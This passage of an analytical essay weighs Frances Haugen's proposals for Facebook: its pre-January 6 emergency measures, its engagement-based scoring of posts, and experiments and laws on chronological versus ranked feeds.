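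She told the Joint Committee that Facebook had identified perhaps 20 such interventions as necessary for the election, and that most were still off at 5 pm Eastern time on the day of the attack. The January 6th Select Committee's staff broadly support her on the timing. They found that Facebook had rolled back at least 34 of the 63 measures from December, and that it began restoring many of them as police were securing the Capitol and continued over several days. Instagram employees reported on the day of the attack that there were "no existing" protections for places such as its list of most-used hashtags, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin found in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About Donald Trump* (2022).

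| Measure | What it depended on | Status when the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker for fast-spreading links to unfamiliar sites | Speed of spread and novelty of the site | Off since 10 December |
| Limit on group invitations | Number of invitations | Off since 16 December |
| No recommendations for groups under 21 days old | Age of the group | On |
| No recommendations for political groups | Topic | On |
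| Demotion in proportion to the likelihood of hate speech or incitement | Classifier score | Off since 3 December |
| Demotion of voter-fraud claims | Keywords | Off since 30 November |

Haugen was less accurate when she said the measures largely had nothing to do with content. The committee's staff give dates for 12 of them. Only two, the circuit breaker and the rule on new groups, did not depend on the subject of a post or group or a judgement of its quality. The rest relied on classifiers, keywords, fact-checks or ratings of news sources. The 12 are a selection, and her 20 may have been more neutral, but Facebook's emergency plan clearly relied heavily on judging content.

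By Haugen's account, Facebook said it had turned the measures off because it did not believe in censorship. A more practical internal reason was that its measurements of violent incitement had returned to their pre-election level by early December. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company to keep its protections until the Georgia runoff on 5 January, its leaders thought such measures were for national events that might overwhelm its usual processes. Facebook's public reply to Haugen's Senate testimony focused on her standing, saying that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives, according to ABC News (2021).

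### Temporary or permanent

Haugen wanted Facebook to keep the platform slower and safer at all times, instead of waiting until "the pot starts boiling over". Her best argument is that emergency settings work only if someone predicts the emergency. On 7 December 2020, a month before the attack on the Capitol, Facebook's security team judged that the protests against the election result were "losing momentum". She told the January 6th Select Committee that because Facebook ran its system "really, really hot", it had few options left except removal by the time a movement turned violent.

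However, most of the measures were in effect while the movement grew. Between election day and the end of November, 321 Stop the Steal groups appeared, and Facebook acted against only 43 of them. Keeping the measures on through December might have limited what the movement did next, but they had not stopped it from forming.

The committee's staff also disagreed with Haugen about motive, blaming Facebook's failure to control the movement more on fear of angering Republican politicians than on the pursuit of engagement. But the invitation limit fits her account better. In February 2021, Facebook's growth team "urgently" asked the company to remove all the emergency measures on groups because they were slowing growth. Facebook decided to use the invitation limit only in emergencies.

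A permanent limit would mostly affect harmless groups. On 10 December 2020, a Facebook employee noted that most of the groups affected by one limit on adding people were for sales or holiday parties, as the election groups had become less active. The burden is small, since people planning a party can send the remaining invitations the next day. But Facebook had little evidence of a benefit to weigh against it, partly because it had tested the limits only briefly.

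Facebook made some of its emergency measures permanent. Around March 2021 it decided to keep political groups and groups less than 21 days old out of its recommendations. The age rule is close to what Haugen wanted. New groups could grow enormously within days, before they had the two or three weeks of posts that Facebook's software needed to classify them reliably. The NUDGE Act, a 2022 Senate bill, drew on content-neutral measures such as friction.

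## Ranking feeds by time or with less weight on engagement

Reshare caps and friction take effect when someone passes a post on. Haugen's third proposal concerns an earlier step, when software decides who sees the post. She often mentioned two remedies together. Facebook could keep ranking feeds but give less weight to predicted reactions, or it could show the newest posts first. These remedies have different drawbacks, and a test of one provides little evidence about the other.

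### How Facebook scored posts

In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's feed, announced that it would give priority to posts that start conversations. The change relied on a measure called meaningful social interactions (MSI). According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, a like earned a post one point in 2018. An emoji reaction such as "Love" or "Angry" earned five, as did a plain reshare. A comment earned 15, and a comment or reshare with a photo, video or link earned 30.

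Take two invented posts, a holiday photo and a rumour about a local school:

| Reaction | Holiday photo | School rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point each) | 120 likes, 120 points | 10 likes, 10 points |
| "Angry" reactions (5 points each) | None | 6 reactions, 30 points |
| Plain comments (15 points each) | None | 6 comments, 90 points |
| Total | 120 points | 130 points |

The rumour ranks higher even though it has 22 reactions and the other post has 120. Reports differ on the value of a comment. CNN, which dates the weights to the first half of 2018, reports that any "significant" comment earned 30 points, and that about five different words were enough to qualify. If all six comments were that long, the rumour would score 220.

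Facebook also adjusted the total for how well people knew each other, multiplying it by 0.5 if they were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A quarrel among strangers would give the rumour only 39 points. The formula therefore favoured friends, as Facebook had promised, but it did not distinguish friendly conversations from fights. CBS News reports that people who commented to complain about a post did not realise that the software would show them more like it as a result.

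Facebook revised the weights several times. It cut the "Angry" reaction to 1.5 points in January 2020 and to zero that September. If nothing else changed, the second cut would leave the rumour with 100 points, fewer than the photo. Haugen told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that until November 2020 an interaction could still count as meaningful even if it was hate speech or bullying.

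The ranking system multiplies these points by the predicted chance of each reaction. If you had a 20% chance of liking the photo and a 2% chance of commenting on the rumour, the photo would score 0.2 points and the rumour 0.3.

### Removing some engagement signals

Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* explains that downstream MSI also made a post more likely to appear in your feed if the software expected people further along the reshare chain to comment on it or share it. Suppose you had a 1% chance of resharing the rumour, and your copy would draw ten comments. In a simplified version of the formula, those comments would add 1.5 points to the rumour's score in your feed, five times as much as your own possible comment, so you would see it mainly because you might pass it to people who would argue about it.

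In spring 2020 Facebook removed this prediction for civic and health posts. It forecast that the change would cut misinformation by 15 to 38%, and Hagey and Horwitz report that early tests had reduced false content. With this change, people keep a ranked feed and lose only a boost that has little to do with what they want to see.

Restricting the change to civic and health posts made it less neutral, because a classifier had to identify those posts. The civic classifier missed much of the civic content in many at-risk countries, so Facebook included the wider change in its Big Levers experiment.

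Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented the wider change to Mark Zuckerberg in April 2020. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues afterwards. He was open to testing it, but Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This condition was hard to meet because the prediction was meant to raise MSI, so removing it was likely to lower MSI even if users were no worse off.

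Good Morning America quotes Haugen as telling the Senate that Zuckerberg "chose to not remove downstream MSI in April of 2020". Stepanov's memo supports this for most posts. Her summary leaves out that Zuckerberg was open to a test, and that Facebook was already making the change for civic and health posts and in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook now agreed with part of Haugen's view, but it again applied the change only to certain subjects. It went on to reduce the prominence of news and civic posts in general (*Changes to the Facebook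 Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, 2025), a policy that demotes good local reporting along with rumours.

### Facebook's test of an unranked feed

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher turned off almost all feed ranking for 0.05% of users. Kantrowitz (2021) revealed the test in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes its main results. Engagement fell significantly, and people hid 50% more posts. They saw more posts from groups and twice as many from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. They also spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting, saw more advertisements, and earned Facebook more money.

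The last result complicates Haugen's claim that Facebook would not slow down reshares because shorter sessions would reduce revenue. If Facebook kept ranking only because it earned more from each visit, the company should have considered dropping it in 2018.

But a change that raises revenue in the short run can reduce it in the long run, because people who have to dig for interesting posts see more advertisements this month but may visit less next year. Techdirt, which used the test to argue against Haugen, concedes this. In 2018, Facebook employees worried that users might eventually leave, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. When Facebook introduced MSI, time spent fell, as the company had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Haugen herself told the committee that Facebook accepted the downsides of engagement-based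 ranking because it kept people producing posts. That explanation fits the 2018 test much better than her claim that shorter sessions mean lost revenue.

Haugen answered the objection that people dislike unranked feeds by saying that Facebook had filled them with posts from groups. "We liked social media before we had an algorithmic feed," she said, but nobody would like a chronological feed in which groups of 500,000 people were "just spraying content". If your friends together wrote 50 posts a day and a single group produced 500 to 1,000, you would get 10 to 20 group posts for every post from a friend. She recalled, without a document, that about 60% of the content in the feed came from groups. She therefore also wanted to redesign groups to work like the chat service Discord, where messages appear in chronological order and people move into separate rooms when one gets crowded.

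An internal Facebook presentation from May 2018 partly supports this reply. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes an employee's argument that ranking had removed almost all the drawbacks of a "bad" friendship, because software would hide the dull friend's posts. People had therefore accepted friends they cared little about. The same is probably true of groups. Switching off ranking for these users shows how a chronological feed handles connections they made while software was filtering their feeds, which is a harder test than Haugen's redesigned Facebook would face. The employee still thought the evidence for ranking was "extensive, and nearly universal", and reported that usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook disabled ranking.

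### The 2020 chronological-feed experiment

The academics who removed reshares from people's feeds before the 2020 election also tested a chronological feed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues describe giving it to randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram for three months. On Facebook, the chronological group spent 37% more time than the average American user, while the control group spent 73% more, so the chronological feed cut time spent by about 21%. This is close to the 20% fall in content viewed that Haugen expected, though time spent and content viewed are slightly different measures.

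The benefits of chronological feeds were less clear. Facebook users saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. They also saw about 15% more political content and 69% more from untrustworthy sources. The likely reason is that Facebook's usual ranking promotes posts that draw reactions but also demotes sources and posts that the company distrusts, and a chronological feed removes both effects. This counts against Haugen's suggestion that simpler feeds would bring less misinformation "for free", at least if the company changes nothing else.

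Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that the control group did not have Facebook's usual feed, because the company was using its break-the-glass measures for part of the experiment. They calculated that the proportion of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by at least 24% in that period. A chronological feed will look worse when compared with a ranked feed that temporarily shows less untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the feeds as they were at the time, and that their paper had already warned that a different algorithm could have given different results.

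Both points can be right. By a rough calculation, the criticism weakens the finding considerably but doesn't reverse it. Suppose Facebook's ordinary ranking would have shown people 100 untrustworthy posts, the emergency settings reduced this to 76, and the chronological feed showed 69% more than that, or 128. The chronological feed would then have shown 28% more untrustworthy posts than ordinary ranking, instead of 69% more. The difference would disappear only if the emergency settings removed about 41 of the 100 posts.

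The experiment found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other important attitudes. As in the reshare experiment, only the volunteers' feeds changed, so they still read posts that other people had written for the ranked feed. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party estimated the 2018 change had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their own behaviour, but some might post less negative material if everyone's feed changed.

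### Evidence from Twitter, X and Bluesky

Studies of other platforms have found a clearer link between engagement-based ranking and hostility. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from the accounts they followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely tweets differ) more anger than the newest ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to political opponents. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

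People liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall but liked the political ones less, which supports Haugen's complaint that engagement is a poor guide to what people want. Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the tweets that users said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards opponents. A platform that ranked posts by survey answers instead of clicks might give people a calmer feed with fewer posts from those who disagreed with them. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, so a real platform might find more tweets from civil opponents to show.

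A later experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, ran for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that 2,000 users received an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a third feed that limited extreme users. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. The third feed was only partly content-neutral, because besides ranking very frequent posters lower, it favoured constructive posts over toxic ones.

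The chronological feed showed users more political content than the ranked feed did on Facebook, but less on Bluesky. The effect depends on the ranking that the chronological feed replaces. Facebook's ranking in late 2020 included years of demotions, emergency settings and the removal of downstream MSI for civic posts. The Bluesky researchers built their ranked feed to maximise engagement, without these accumulated changes. Their experiment is therefore a fairer test of Haugen's claim about engagement-based ranking in general, while the Facebook experiment is better evidence of what would have happened if Facebook had switched to a chronological feed in 2020. Platformer raised a related objection to Haugen's argument in 2021, saying that polarising posts had also circulated on Twitter and Instagram when their feeds were chronological.

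In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found evidence that ranking can change people's opinions. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

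Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them, so the activists' posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. If this is right, the null result on Facebook does not show that ranking was harmless, because the volunteers had used a ranked feed for years. A chronological option would do most for people who had not yet followed many accounts. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The effect also depended on which posts X favoured in 2023. Neither switch affected dislike of the other party.

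Another experiment on X did change that dislike. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's ranked feeds. Over ten days, this shifted feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The result is good evidence that ranking matters, but the remedy needs software to decide which posts are hostile, the kind of decision Haugen wanted to avoid.

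Researchers can use simulations to change the feed for everyone at once, though the results depend on how they model users. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network with language models as users. A chronological feed distributed attention more evenly but made extreme content more prominent. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a mathematical model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. In their model, the chronological feed led people to engage with a wider range of politicians and news outlets and reduced the separation between audiences, with a modest drop in engagement. The model keeps the politicians' and outlets' posts fixed, so it cannot show whether the Polish party would return to making half its posts positive.

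### Laws on personalised feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed option that is not based on profiling the user. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains how to find Facebook's version, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts, without recommendations. Few people look for such settings. In 2023, 76% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study of X were using the ranked feed, which was the default. Meta's apps kept returning users to the personalised feed, so in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to let Dutch users keep their choice, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom.

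Two 2024 laws, California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, go further for minors. They prohibit platforms from giving children "addictive feeds", which select or rank posts using information about the user, without a parent's consent. A chronological feed of accounts the child follows remains legal. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the act takes effect 180 days after the final version. From January 2027, California's law also requires platforms to take steps to establish users' ages.

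NetChoice, a trade group that represents Meta and Google, challenged the Californian law, arguing that choosing posts is a form of speech. Under the First Amendment, courts apply a more lenient test to a content-neutral law than to one that depends on what people say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed by its own standards. The court did not decide whether this covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A company that defends its ranking by saying it only reflects what users click on may therefore have a weaker claim to protection.

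A federal district judge refused to block California's feed rule at the end of 2024, treating it as a content-neutral restriction on speech, if it restricted speech at all. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court also left the rule in place. It held that NetChoice, which had challenged the rule, had not justified striking it down for every platform, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own challenges that November.

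The Ninth Circuit did block another part of the law, which would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The court found this rule content-based because it singled out one kind of information. Hiding like counts requires no judgement about the posts themselves, so a design rule can be neutral in Haugen's sense and still fail in court.
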